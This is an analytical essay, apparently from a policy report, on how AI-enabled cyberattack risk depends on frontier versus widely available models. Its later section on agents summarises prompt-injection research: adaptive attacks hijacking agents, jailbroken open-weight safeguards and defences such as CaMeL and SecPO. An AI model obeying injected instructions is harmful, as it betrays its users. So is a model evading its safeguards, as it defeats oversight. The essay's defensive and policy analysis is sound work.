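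The argument's weakness is that the least careful company can lead the others to lower their safeguards. Under OpenAI's clause, the rival's safeguards set the minimum, so if the rival has none, even weak safeguards exceed it. OpenAI's condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this. But if the company judges each change separately, the condition has the same problem as a moving baseline, because several small increases in risk can add up to a meaningful one.

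With a saturated attack, every developer can correctly argue that its own model adds almost nothing, which leaves nobody responsible for the total harm.

OpenAI may not keep its clause when it rewrites its framework. The company said the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

### Measuring the attacker's costs

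In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (March 2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed measuring how much AI reduces the time, skill and money an attack takes. Their "cost collapse" argument is that these requirements have kept most attackers away from the more difficult kinds of attack. If AI greatly reduces what the most demanding steps require, many more people can attempt such attacks.

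The proposal tracks the cost of seven common types of attack, much as a consumer price index tracks the cost of a typical basket of shopping. The seven include phishing, which most capability thresholds leave out. The researchers chose them by looking at more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and at records of major incidents. They then used expert estimates and data from past break-ins to find which stages cost attackers most.

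As with the bank theft described earlier, a model's effect depends on which stage it improves. If a fraud costs $1,000, including $50 to write the emails and $800 to get the money out, a model that writes the emails for free saves the attacker only $50, while one that halves the cost of getting the money out saves $400.

For each resource-intensive stage, Rodriguez and colleagues would test how much time a model saves, how reliably it succeeds, how much expertise its user needs, and how easily it can repeat the work on other targets. They would combine the results into a "cost differential score" for the model.

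A score that accounts for cost can keep rising after success rates have stopped. If an attack costs $10 per target and works 90% of the time, each success costs about $11.11. A model that raises the success rate to 92% at the same price lowers the cost per success to $10.87. A model that keeps the success rate at 90% but cuts the price to $1 per target lowers it to $1.11, so the attacker gets ten times as many victims for the same money. In an uplift trial that counted only successes, the more expensive model would score higher.

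An index can also show cumulative change. If five releases each cut the cost of an attack by 20%, the attack would then cost about a third of the original price (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33), and anyone following the index from the beginning would notice.

The Active Site trial gives a small real example of a gain that success rates can miss. People with AI grew cells successfully about six days earlier on average, and with fewer attempts. That difference was statistically significant, while the difference in how many people succeeded was not. Because people worked on several tasks in parallel, the result shows that those with AI got through the work faster, but not exactly how many hours AI saved them on growing cells.

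Effort is harder to measure than success, though. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that estimates of the effort behind each stage are subjective and depend on the circumstances. The main result of their first test was still a count of successes. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of 50 hacking challenges, including both of the easiest and one of the 12 hardest. To turn that count into a change in effort, someone has to estimate how much effort the same work would have taken an attacker without the model, which still means choosing a baseline.

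The basket can also become outdated, because attackers may switch to a kind of attack that has become easier. The researchers plan to keep updating the basket for this reason. Their conclusion that AI mainly made attackers faster and let them attack more targets, without giving them breakthrough abilities, is already out of date. It described a model from early 2025, about a year before Claude Mythos Preview's browser exploits.

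## Does harm grow with the capability of the best model?

Most rules for AI concentrate on the newest models, for a reason that seems almost too obvious to spell out:

1. More capable models make worse attacks possible.
2. The newest models are the most capable.
3. So the risk is greatest at the frontier.

The conclusion also requires that harm depend mainly on what the best model can do. Harm might depend more on how many people carry out attacks with the models they already have.

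### A scam and a blackout

The expected harm from one kind of attack is the total harm described earlier, averaged over many years like this one:

attempts × success rate × loss per success

Suppose criminals send a million scam messages a year, 4% of them succeed, and each success costs the victim $500. Victims lose $20 million in total. A better model that lifts the success rate to 4.4% adds $2 million to that loss. If the criminals keep the old model and send ten times as many messages, they add $180 million.

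If ten groups a year attempt an attack that would do $1 billion in damage, perhaps by cutting off a region's electricity, and each has a 1% chance of success, the expected annual loss is $100 million. A model that raises each group's chance to 5% increases the expected loss by $400 million.

The argument therefore holds for the blackout but not for the scam. A 10% rise in any of the three factors raises the harm by 10%, but some factors can rise much further than others. A better model hardly changes the success rate of a saturated attack like the scam, while the number of messages can grow tenfold once they are cheap enough to send. The blackout's success rate starts near zero, so a better model can raise it a lot, and few people want to attempt one.

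So many messages would probably make people warier, but even if the success rate halved to 2%, the larger campaign would cost victims $100 million, five times the original loss.

A better model could also increase how much each victim loses. If it kept victims talking for weeks and took $5,000 from each instead of $500, total losses would rise by $180 million with the same number of victims. So the argument fails for scams only as long as better models don't make each victim lose much more.

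Past losses are a much better guide to the risk of scams than to the risk of blackouts. Banks would notice within weeks if scams became five times as successful. With ten independent attempts to cause a blackout in a year, the chance that all of them fail is about 90% if each has a 1% chance of success and about 60% if each has a 5% chance. A year without a blackout is only 1.5 times as likely at the lower success rate, so the success rate could grow fivefold without anyone noticing.

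### Better for a few, cheaper for everyone

The formula describes a single year, but abilities spread to more people over time. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why the best models improve while more people gain access to existing capabilities. Chips improve, and developers learn to train models with less computation, so the cost of reaching a given level of performance keeps falling. Training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

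Pilz and colleagues express a model's performance as p = f(i), where p is performance, i is the money spent on computation for training, and f improves over time. As f improves, more people can afford any given level of performance (the "access effect"), and any given sum buys a better model (the "performance effect"). The companies that spend the most therefore stay ahead even as others reach the leaders' earlier performance.

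In one example, a leading AI company, a smaller company and an individual all start out unable to train a model with some ability X. The leading company can do so after one round of improvements, the smaller company after two and the individual after three. By then the leading company is far beyond X.

The leading company's model is the first place where anyone could discover a new AI capability, such as the ability to cause a blackout. Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing the biggest spenders can address the most severe risks "at least for a time", provided that those risks come from the most capable models.

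However, the harm can peak after the ability has spread to weaker models. With ten groups and a 5% chance of success, the expected loss from blackouts was $500 million a year. If cheap access to the same ability lets 100 groups try, the expected loss rises to $5 billion a year, even though the model they use is by then far from the best. Monitoring the best models gives early warning of such an attack, but most of the damage may come later.

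Some tasks also have a performance ceiling, beyond which a better model is no more useful. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so further progress hardly matters. A saturated attack has the same kind of ceiling, where its success curve flattens. At that point the performance effect no longer helps scammers, but the access effect still increases their number. A ceiling can also hurt defenders, because they can no longer rely on a better model to give them an advantage over the attacker, though they may still be able to run many more copies of it.

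In its simplest form, the account makes two assumptions that Pilz and colleagues acknowledge are false: that developers spend a constant amount, and that everyone uses only models they have trained themselves. AI companies' investment rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, which widened the leaders' advantage. When a company publishes its model's weights, it narrows that advantage by giving people capabilities they could never have afforded to train.

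New dangers may not always appear first in the largest models. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was trained with about a thousandth of the computation used for GPT-3. Pilz and colleagues point out that similar specialised tools could help somebody design a biological weapon, though they still expect most dangerous abilities to appear first in large general-purpose models.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

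By late 2026, the best open-weight models were three to seven months behind the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. The gap depends on the ability measured, the test used and the date.

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) compares models' hacking ability using an index compiled by Epoch AI. In mid-October, the best open-weight model on the index was GLM-5.3, which scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

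*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared general ability using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On December 3, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with a score of 337, which a publicly available closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Kimi K3.1 Pro had been 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. The other 29 days of its lag are the time that passed after the release. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day and falls when somebody releases a better open-weight model, so a single figure can make open-weight models look closer or further away than they usually are.

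The longer lag for hacking doesn't prove that hacking skill spreads more slowly than other skills. Lee and Barry published their figure before the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, and the two indexes contain different tests. Over the summer, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had put the hacking lag at a slightly shorter four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

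The range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated company network, where a full attack took 32 steps, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it had few networks to test on. It also warned that open-weight models might not repeat the jump that Mythos Preview made in April.

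GLM-5.3 came close enough to worry Anthropic. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it also had strong abilities to build complete exploits on its own. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never worked on Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison because it sells a competing product, but AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of the earlier open-weight models.

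By the time an ability reaches open-weight models, it may also cost much less to use. On tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro both solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Opus and estimated 28 cents for DeepSeek. An attacker with a fixed budget could make about 45 times as many attempts at such tasks with DeepSeek. On the simulated network, DeepSeek did not get as far as Opus, so the saving applies only to work that the cheaper model can do.

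The largest open-weight models don't fit on an ordinary home computer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises a 2025 analysis which found that open-weight models that do fit matched frontier performance within a year. An attacker who doesn't want to rent a server has to wait slightly longer than one who does.

### What can defenders do with six months?

For an attack that only the best models can carry out, the lag sets the length of the defender's window that OpenAI describes. How much that time helps depends on how fast defenders work. If a closed model reveals a flaw, a fix comes out the same day, and the share of computers without the fix halves every two months, then 35% of computers are still open to attack after three months and 12.5% after six. Halving the lag from six months to three would nearly triple the number of computers exposed when attackers get the ability.

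Fasano and colleagues report that defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before similar models became widely available. This is a benefit of holding the model back, but finding a flaw takes much less time than installing the fix on everyone's computer. Most of the flaws that reviewers had confirmed by late May still had no fix.

A fix can help attackers before users receive it. Firefox's developers publish changes to its code before the update goes out. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working exploits, which it did for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each. The victim would only have had to open a web page. A defender who uses the head start to find flaws but takes weeks to ship each fix may lose much of the advantage.

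The lag is also less useful if no good defence can be built. Pilz and colleagues warn that biology may favour the attacker, because even an excellent model might not find a cure for a toxin that somebody designed with a weaker one. In that case, six months' notice is mostly useful for keeping the weaker model away from people who would misuse it.

### When both sides improve

In the blackout example, only the attackers got a better model. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. They write the attacker's expected success as F(A, D), where A is the attacker's investment and D is the defender's, and compare D with the smallest A that gives the attacker a chosen level of success.

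If a defender spends $1 million and an attacker needs $250,000 to match it, the ratio of defender to attacker spending is 4. If the defender doubles its spending and the attacker now needs $1 million, the ratio falls to 2, so attacking has become harder relative to defending. The ratio would have stayed at 4 if the attacker's required spending had risen in proportion, to $500,000.

Garfinkel and Dafoe find that in simple models of both land invasions and attacks through unknown software flaws, rising investment first favours the attacker and then the defender. They explain this with the example of a border wall. A wall along half the border does little good because the attacker goes round it, so a wall along the whole border is far more than twice as useful. The attacker gains by finding gaps until investment is high enough for the defender to cover nearly everything.

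The same pattern appears in a made-up software example. A program has 20 unknown flaws, and an attacker and a defender each independently find a share x of them. Against customers who install updates, the attacker can use only the flaws it found and the defender missed, on average 20x(1 − x), but a customer who never installs updates is exposed to all 20x flaws the attacker finds.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable against updated software | Usable against software never updated |
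| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 50% | 5 | 10 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 18 |
| 99% | 0.2 | 19.8 |

As attackers and defenders both get better models, people who install updates become less safe at first and then much safer, while people who don't install them only become less safe. The expected harm from the best models could therefore fall for a large technology company that installs updates in the same year that it rises for a small hospital that doesn't.

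*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) similarly objects to relying on Garfinkel and Dafoe's result, because it helps only companies that invest in defence. Customers of Apple or Google benefit from what those companies spend on security, but many organisations also run software of their own that no supplier will fix.

It isn't clear where on this path most software was in late 2026. The surge in patches in October shows that defenders were finding far more flaws than before, but not how many remained, since ten patches could mean ten flaws fixed out of 20 or out of 1,000.

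### New attacks or more of the old ones?

People who think the most capable models pose most of the risk usually have attacks like the blackout in mind. Fasano and colleagues describe Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself, which earlier models could do only in part. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* reports that leading developers and government testing institutes now treat a major cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack using AI as a credible concern. We can learn little about such attacks from the long record of ordinary scams, and waiting for the first one to learn more would mean accepting serious harm.

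But even the Belfer Center paper covers more than frontier models. It examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to an attack, and a distributor can make a model available to a terrorist long after better models have come out.

The security researcher Joshua Saxe thinks the fears are exaggerated. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) wrote in July that models able to deceive people had been widely available for years, yet attackers hadn't transformed how they work. Saxe takes this as support for the idea that defenders gain more from AI than attackers do, because there are more defenders, they have more computing power, and they can check their software before releasing it, while skilled attackers can already break into almost any organisation without AI.

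But the observation about deception may show only that criminals were never limited by their ability to write the message, as Lukošiūtė and Swanda inferred for phishing. If so, it is weak evidence about exploits for well-defended software, which most attackers lacked the skill to develop.

Who gains the skill also matters. If the best teams could already break in anywhere, a new model adds little to their success rate, but it may let a thousand other people try the same. Saxe wrote before the NCSC reported the autumn's rise in AI-assisted attacks. That rise at least partly answers Saxe, although the NCSC found no new kind of weakness behind it.

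Saxe's strongest argument is against restricting access to closed models. If open-weight models are only months behind, keeping a closed model from the public also keeps it from most defenders, while attackers will soon have something similar. Attackers may avoid closed models anyway, because the developers monitor them. The argument is persuasive when open-weight models are about to gain the same ability, but less so in the months before, when only the closed model has it and its developer can give defenders access first.

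Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, publicly reconsidered a similar position. In early October, Lambert had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview's weights had leaked in April. GLM-5.3, which had about the same abilities, had already been available for over a month, with little public sign of disaster. Lambert expected attacks to increase faster than they already were, but not to jump suddenly.

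Writing after the disclosures of late October, Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stands by the earlier argument but admits to being nervous about it. Lambert now finds "fine" too mild a word for what the software industry is going through, at least for anyone who hadn't expected a difficult period. Lambert still distinguishes between technology companies working very hard to keep their customers safe and public infrastructure failing, which hadn't happened. Even the Firefox exploit would have required an attacker to set up a web page and get people to visit it.

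GLM-5.3 is a poor test of what an April leak would have done, though, because by the time its weights came out, defenders had spent months using Mythos Preview to look for flaws. Attackers with the same ability in April would have faced software that nobody had yet searched this way. If the aftermath of GLM-5.3 was mild, the delay may partly explain why. A month or two is also too short to rule out a rare catastrophe, as the blackout calculation shows. Still, people who predicted immediate chaos from any open-weight model of this strength were wrong about the timing, and Lambert is right to hold them to the prediction.

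In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make a broader argument against concentrating on the best model. They expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on how quickly people and organisations change than on advances in the models. They also expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they want many kinds of defence. They think the most neglected of these is resilience, such as a hospital's ability to get its computers running again quickly after an attack.

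Kapoor and colleagues write about AI in general, not crime. In crime, slow organisations can both limit an attack and prolong it. A gang that steals more passwords still needs people to move the money. But defenders are also organisations, often much larger than the gangs. Saxe lists weaknesses that most attackers rely on, such as exposed administration pages, missing second login steps and outdated software. Neither exploiting nor fixing these requires a new model. If a hospital needs a year to replace its login system, a lag of three months leaves it about as exposed as a lag of seven.

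Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing things down can gain valuable time. The case for doing so is strongest where an attacker needs almost no organisation, for instance if one person with a capable enough model could cause a blackout alone.

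## Which measures reach attacks that weak models can already make?

A rule can forbid a harmful use of AI regardless of how capable the model is. Since December 2, 2026, for example, the EU has banned apps that make fake nude images of real people. Other measures protect the target so that the attack no longer works, or try to limit what attackers can get from models. Protecting the target works best for most attacks that weak models can already make, but the burden falls on millions of users and organisations instead of a few AI companies.

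### Banning a use

Nudification apps turn an ordinary photo of someone into a realistic nude image or sexual video, and they don't need a frontier model to do it. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, reports that at least two popular websites send photos to a model they label as Qwen, the name of Alibaba's open-weight models.

The ban covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. The conditions quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) bar companies from offering a system in the EU whose purpose is to make such material. They also bar companies from offering a general image generator that foreseeably makes it "without requiring significant technical modification",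 unless the system has reasonable and adequate safeguards.

A deployer, meaning someone who uses an AI system rather than supplying it, breaks the ban only by using the system to make such material. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 doesn't count people who use AI for private purposes as deployers, so criminal law has to deal with most individual users.

None of these conditions depends on training computation or a level of ability, and old or small models are not exempt. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), developers may still build models that can make such images if their safeguards, such as cleaned training data or filters on the output, are up to date and demonstrably reduce misuse.

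In April, AlgorithmWatch (2026), a non-profit organisation, objected that the ban could make open-source developers liable when other people misuse or jailbreak their models despite reasonable precautions. The final wording partly addresses this by excluding results that require significant modification and taking account of how a developer released the model. But Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, wanted the ban to also cover the misuse of open-weight models and "gateway" sites that lead visitors to nudification tools. They had linked about one in six women in the European Parliament to sexual deepfakes.

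National authorities enforce most of the ban. The EU's AI Office handles systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and those that are part of very large platforms. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, victims can complain to the authorities or go directly to court, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. For small companies, the maximum is the lower of the two, as Jarovsky notes. A website with a turnover of €2 million could therefore be fined at most €140,000, so an order to shut down is probably the bigger threat.

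On the ban's first day, nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy. The ten received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Mantzarlis and a colleague gave ten sites a realistic AI-generated picture of a person who doesn't exist. None rejected it because of its content, and six showed a nude result for free. Using a fictional person was the responsible way to test, but the ban covers only identifiable people, so the test doesn't prove that the sites break the law. The sites mostly rely on users to tick a box saying they have consent. Mantzarlis suggests letting regulators see how the sites process photos, or creating a legal way to test them with photos donated by real people.

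One day is too short to judge a ban, and NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reports that one site under Estonian law appeared to be gone. But not every authority was ready. Ireland's AI office was five months old, and Austria's Green party (Grüne, 2026) said the country had not yet named an authority. The Commission also asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep these apps off their services. This may achieve more than fining small foreign companies, because a site that sells to the public has to be easy to find.

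A similar ban would do much less to stop phishing, which is already a crime in most countries. Nudification sites advertise what they do, but someone who writes fake parcel emails at home with a small model doesn't, and the emails look like real ones. A ban could reach people who openly sell phishing or injection tools, but a ban on hacking software such as Artex would also take it away from the security testers it was built for.

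### Protecting the target

A security key or passkey works only at the web address where the user registered it, so a phishing page collects nothing that a thief can use elsewhere.

Google measured how well basic account protections work in a year-long study, *How effective is basic account hygiene at preventing hijacking* (2019). A code sent by text message blocked all automated attacks, 96% of bulk phishing attacks and 76% of targeted ones. None of the users who relied only on security keys fell for targeted phishing. The attacker's effort therefore made a big difference against text-message codes, where targeted attacks got through six times as often as bulk ones (24% against 4%), but no difference against security keys.

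People who used security keys in 2019 were probably more careful than average, so their record alone is weak evidence that the keys stop phishing. How the keys work is better evidence, and they work the same way whether a person or an AI model wrote the email.

Login checks burden users and the organisations that run the accounts. In one of Google's experiments, 38% of users didn't have their phone with them when asked to confirm a login. People also lose security keys, and if an organisation restores access over the phone, attackers will call and pretend to be the user. No login check can protect people who transfer the money themselves because they believed a fraudulent email.

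For software flaws, the nearest equivalent is to install updates sooner. In *Software Updates Strategies*, Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci (2022) studied 350 campaigns by 86 skilled hacking groups between 2008 and 2020. Most of the campaigns used flaws that were already public. They calculated that an organisation that waits a month to install updates has odds of a break-in 4.9 times as high as one that installs them immediately, and 9.1 times as high if it waits three months. Between 14% and 33% of the attacks would still have succeeded against an organisation that updated immediately.

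These figures come from replaying past attacks against different update schedules, not from an experiment. But they suggest that delaying updates substantially raises the risk of compromise, even by skilled attackers, who might have been expected to use zero-days.

Organisations delay updates because an update can break other software and testing takes staff time. The study suggested installing only the 12% of updates that fixed publicly known flaws, which took less work and hardly changed the odds of a break-in compared with installing every update. This would probably save less work now, because AI finds so many flaws that far more updates fix a known one.

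### Agents that injected text can't steer

The owner of an AI agent can limit what injected text can trigger. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues describe a system called CaMeL that does this without making the model any better at spotting injections. One model sees only the user's request and writes a fixed plan. A second model reads the emails and web pages but can't use any tools. Ordinary software carries out the plan and tracks where each piece of information came from, so it can refuse, for instance, to send a private file to an address taken from a stranger's email.

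An agent protected by CaMeL completed fewer of the tasks in AgentDojo than one without this protection (77% compared with 84%). CaMeL also doesn't stop injected text from distorting a summary, and most of the successful attacks in *BrowseSafe++* only changed what the agent told its user.

Developers can also train the model itself to resist attacks. Meta-SecAlign trains a model on tampered text while keeping its answers close to those of the original model, to preserve its usefulness. But Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) found in *SecPO* that the original model often obeys the attacker on tampered text, so the training holds the model close to the behaviour it is supposed to remove.

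They instead keep the model close to an ideal one that behaves as though the injection weren't there:

π_ideal(answer | tampered text) = π_original(answer | clean text)

Here π is the probability that a model gives a certain answer. No such ideal model exists, but the researchers tampered with the training texts themselves and kept the clean versions, so they can calculate the right-hand side by showing the original model the clean text. They also trained on much stronger attacks, each the best of up to 240 candidates.

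With the method applied to Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open-weight model, a strong adaptive attack allowed up to 800 attempts per case succeeded in 8.8% of AgentDojo cases, compared with 78.8% for Meta-SecAlign. The model did about as well as before on nine tests of ordinary work. Across three kinds of adaptive attack, the highest success rate was 13.3%, down from 94.0%.

So an agent can resist injection well without running on a frontier model. Searching for strong attacks during training takes a lot of computation, but the researchers published the attacks they found. Training on these alone cut attack success rates by a factor of 2.5 to 22.5, so a small company can get much of the benefit without paying for the search. If 1,000 agents were all like the AgentDojo cases, an attacker who could try 800 times against each would still hijack about 88 of them, which is a good reason to also limit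 what a hijacked agent can do.

Google combines the two approaches in its office software. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes asking the user to confirm certain actions, restricting which tools an agent may use one after another, and training Gemini to ignore planted instructions. Gavish reports that the training made attacks succeed less often but doesn't say by how much. Confirmation is easy to add, but people who have to approve many harmless actions a day may stop reading the requests.

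### Testing products again when attackers improve

Stronger attacker models tend to succeed more often against the same target, so a product can become less safe without changing. Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend retesting existing AI products whenever a substantially stronger open-weight model comes out.

This fills a gap in capability thresholds, which a company normally checks when it releases its own new model. The company that runs the product would pay for the tests. In the second half of 2026, it would have had to repeat them about every two months, after the releases of Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. Google already tests its office software continuously, with and without each defence, but a small company with a customer service agent built on someone else's model may not have anyone who can run such tests.

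A stronger general model isn't always a stronger attacker. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 did about equally well at injection despite their different hacking scores, so some of the repeat tests would find nothing new. The trigger can also miss a real change, because, as Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge, exam scores may not reveal the danger if someone trains a weak model specifically to attack. A company would also do well to retest after a new attack method comes out.

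Retesting is most useful where attackers are starting to succeed. If an agent already obeys almost any instruction it reads, one test with a cheap model is enough to show this, and the owner needs to repair the agent rather than retest it.

### Changing what models know and who may use them

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the open-weight model's training to try to make it less useful to hackers. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still well above the 33% scored by its predecessor, Kimi K3.

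The removal thus cancelled about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3 (9.5 of 57.5 points). It also doubled the share of tasks on which the model fails, from 9.5% to 19%, but an attacker may be able to make up for that by trying again. If failures were independent, two tries with the weakened model would succeed 96% of the time, compared with 90.5% for one try with the original. The real figure for two tries is probably lower, because some tasks may now be beyond the model altogether.

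An attacker can also try to train the skill back into a model. Saxe argues that such training can make open-weight models more useful to attackers than closed ones. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training, so it probably still has whatever it learned about hacking before then.

Removing material from the training data seems to last longer, at least in biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained small models on text filtered to remove information relevant to biological weapons. The models resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on that information, but they could still use it when someone included it in a prompt. Hacking skill may be harder to filter out because it overlaps heavily with ordinary programming, which most customers want these models for.

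The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a model that may have been held back by missing training material. Kimi K3 was good at programming but weak at building exploits. One possible explanation is that it learned from the answers of Anthropic's models, which block advanced hacking requests. US officials have accused Moonshot, its developer, of copying in this way. If a lack of examples did hold Kimi K3 back, the effect didn't last long. Its successor was far better at hacking about three months later, even with material removed.

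Moonshot still deserves some credit for giving up part of a test score it could have advertised, but the removal does nothing about phishing or weak passwords.

On November 20, the Republican chairs of two US House committees recommended barring Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American ones. They warned that removing the Chinese models later would take years, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026).

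These proposals protect organisations from the models they run themselves, but they wouldn't stop a criminal from downloading the same models. Attackers easily hijacked GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in Google's experiment, so replacing such models could reduce prompt injection if the replacements were harder to hijack. For that purpose, though, setting a standard for resistance to injection would make more sense than choosing models by country.

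Saxe also wants more American open-weight models, because a hostile government could influence Chinese models that run commands on important servers. Saxe concedes that stronger American models would help attackers too, but considers this the smaller danger. Saxe is right that another open-weight model gives attackers little extra help with attacks that are already saturated. The trade-off is harder for exploits, because the next open-weight model may be the first that can develop them.

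A court can order a company to stop distributing a model's weights, but the order doesn't affect copies people already have. Any limit on an open-weight model therefore has to come before its release, when nobody can be sure what others will later train it to do.

### Watching accounts

A company that runs a model on its own servers can check how people use it for signs of crime and close the accounts involved. Such a company could reasonably have flagged the firewall attacker's request for help getting further into a victim's network. This works for weak models as well as strong ones, as long as the company still runs them.

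Monitoring works best when the request itself looks criminal. A request to write an email about a parcel delivery doesn't, and hacking requests often come from security staff testing their own systems. Suppose 10 in 100,000 accounts belong to criminals, and the monitoring system catches nine of them but also flags 0.1% of honest users. The flagged accounts would then include nine criminals and about 100 honest customers. Someone would have to check them all, which costs money and means reading private conversations.

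Providers can't monitor models that attackers run on their own computers. Closing accounts may even push criminals toward these local models. That still makes their work harder if the local model is worse at the task, but for generic phishing it is only slightly worse.

### Adapting to what has already spread

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) make the general case for measures that don't depend on controlling models. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI ability at a given level of spread. They argue that controlling who develops and gets models becomes harder as more developers are able to build them, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones. They want adaptation to complement such controls, not replace them.

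"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" distinguishes between avoiding a harmful use, defending against it and remedying the damage. If an attacker wants to encrypt a hospital's files for ransom, the police can make the crime riskier, secure logins can keep the attacker out, and backups can get the hospital working again within a day. The backups help whether the attacker used a frontier model, a cheap one or none at all.

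The main objection is that adaptation can come too late. Suppose a society takes a new scam seriously only after 1,000 incidents, then stops it completely. If there would otherwise have been 100,000, it has prevented 99% of the harm. But a society that learns only from incidents can't prevent a disaster caused by the first attack.

Adaptation can start before an incident. A power company, for example, can practise restarting the grid before anybody attacks it. But it is hard to get money for a danger that hasn't yet hurt anyone. The 600 firewalls still had weak passwords, even though secure logins have existed for years. For a rare attack that only the best models make possible, holding back those models gives people time to prepare, so capability thresholds and adaptation are both needed.

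Thresholds do little in the other cases. The table roughly rates how far each measure would reach each kind of attack if people enforced it properly. "Simple intrusion" means breaking in through weak passwords or old flaws.

| Measure | Generic phishing | Spear phishing | Prompt injection | Simple intrusion | New exploits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability thresholds | No | Hardly | Hardly | Hardly | Yes, for some months |
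| Ban on a use | Only openly sold tools | Only openly sold tools | Only openly sold tools | Hardly, as testers need the same tools | Hardly, for the same reason |
| Phishing-resistant login | Yes, for stolen passwords | Yes, for stolen passwords | No | Yes, for weak passwords | No |
| Prompt patching | No | No | No | Yes, for old flaws | Only once a fix exists |
| Safer agent design and training | No | No | Yes, mostly | No | No |
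| Retesting AI products | No | No | Yes, if owners repair what they find | No | No |
| Removing hacking material from training | No | No | Unknown | Hardly | Partly, until someone retrains the model |
| Barring Chinese models from sensitive work | No | No | Only if the replacements resist better | No | No |
| Account monitoring | Hardly | Partly, on hosted models | Partly, on hosted models | Partly, on hosted models | Partly, on hosted models |
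| Backups and recovery plans | Hardly | Hardly | For deleted files | Limit the damage | Limit the damage |
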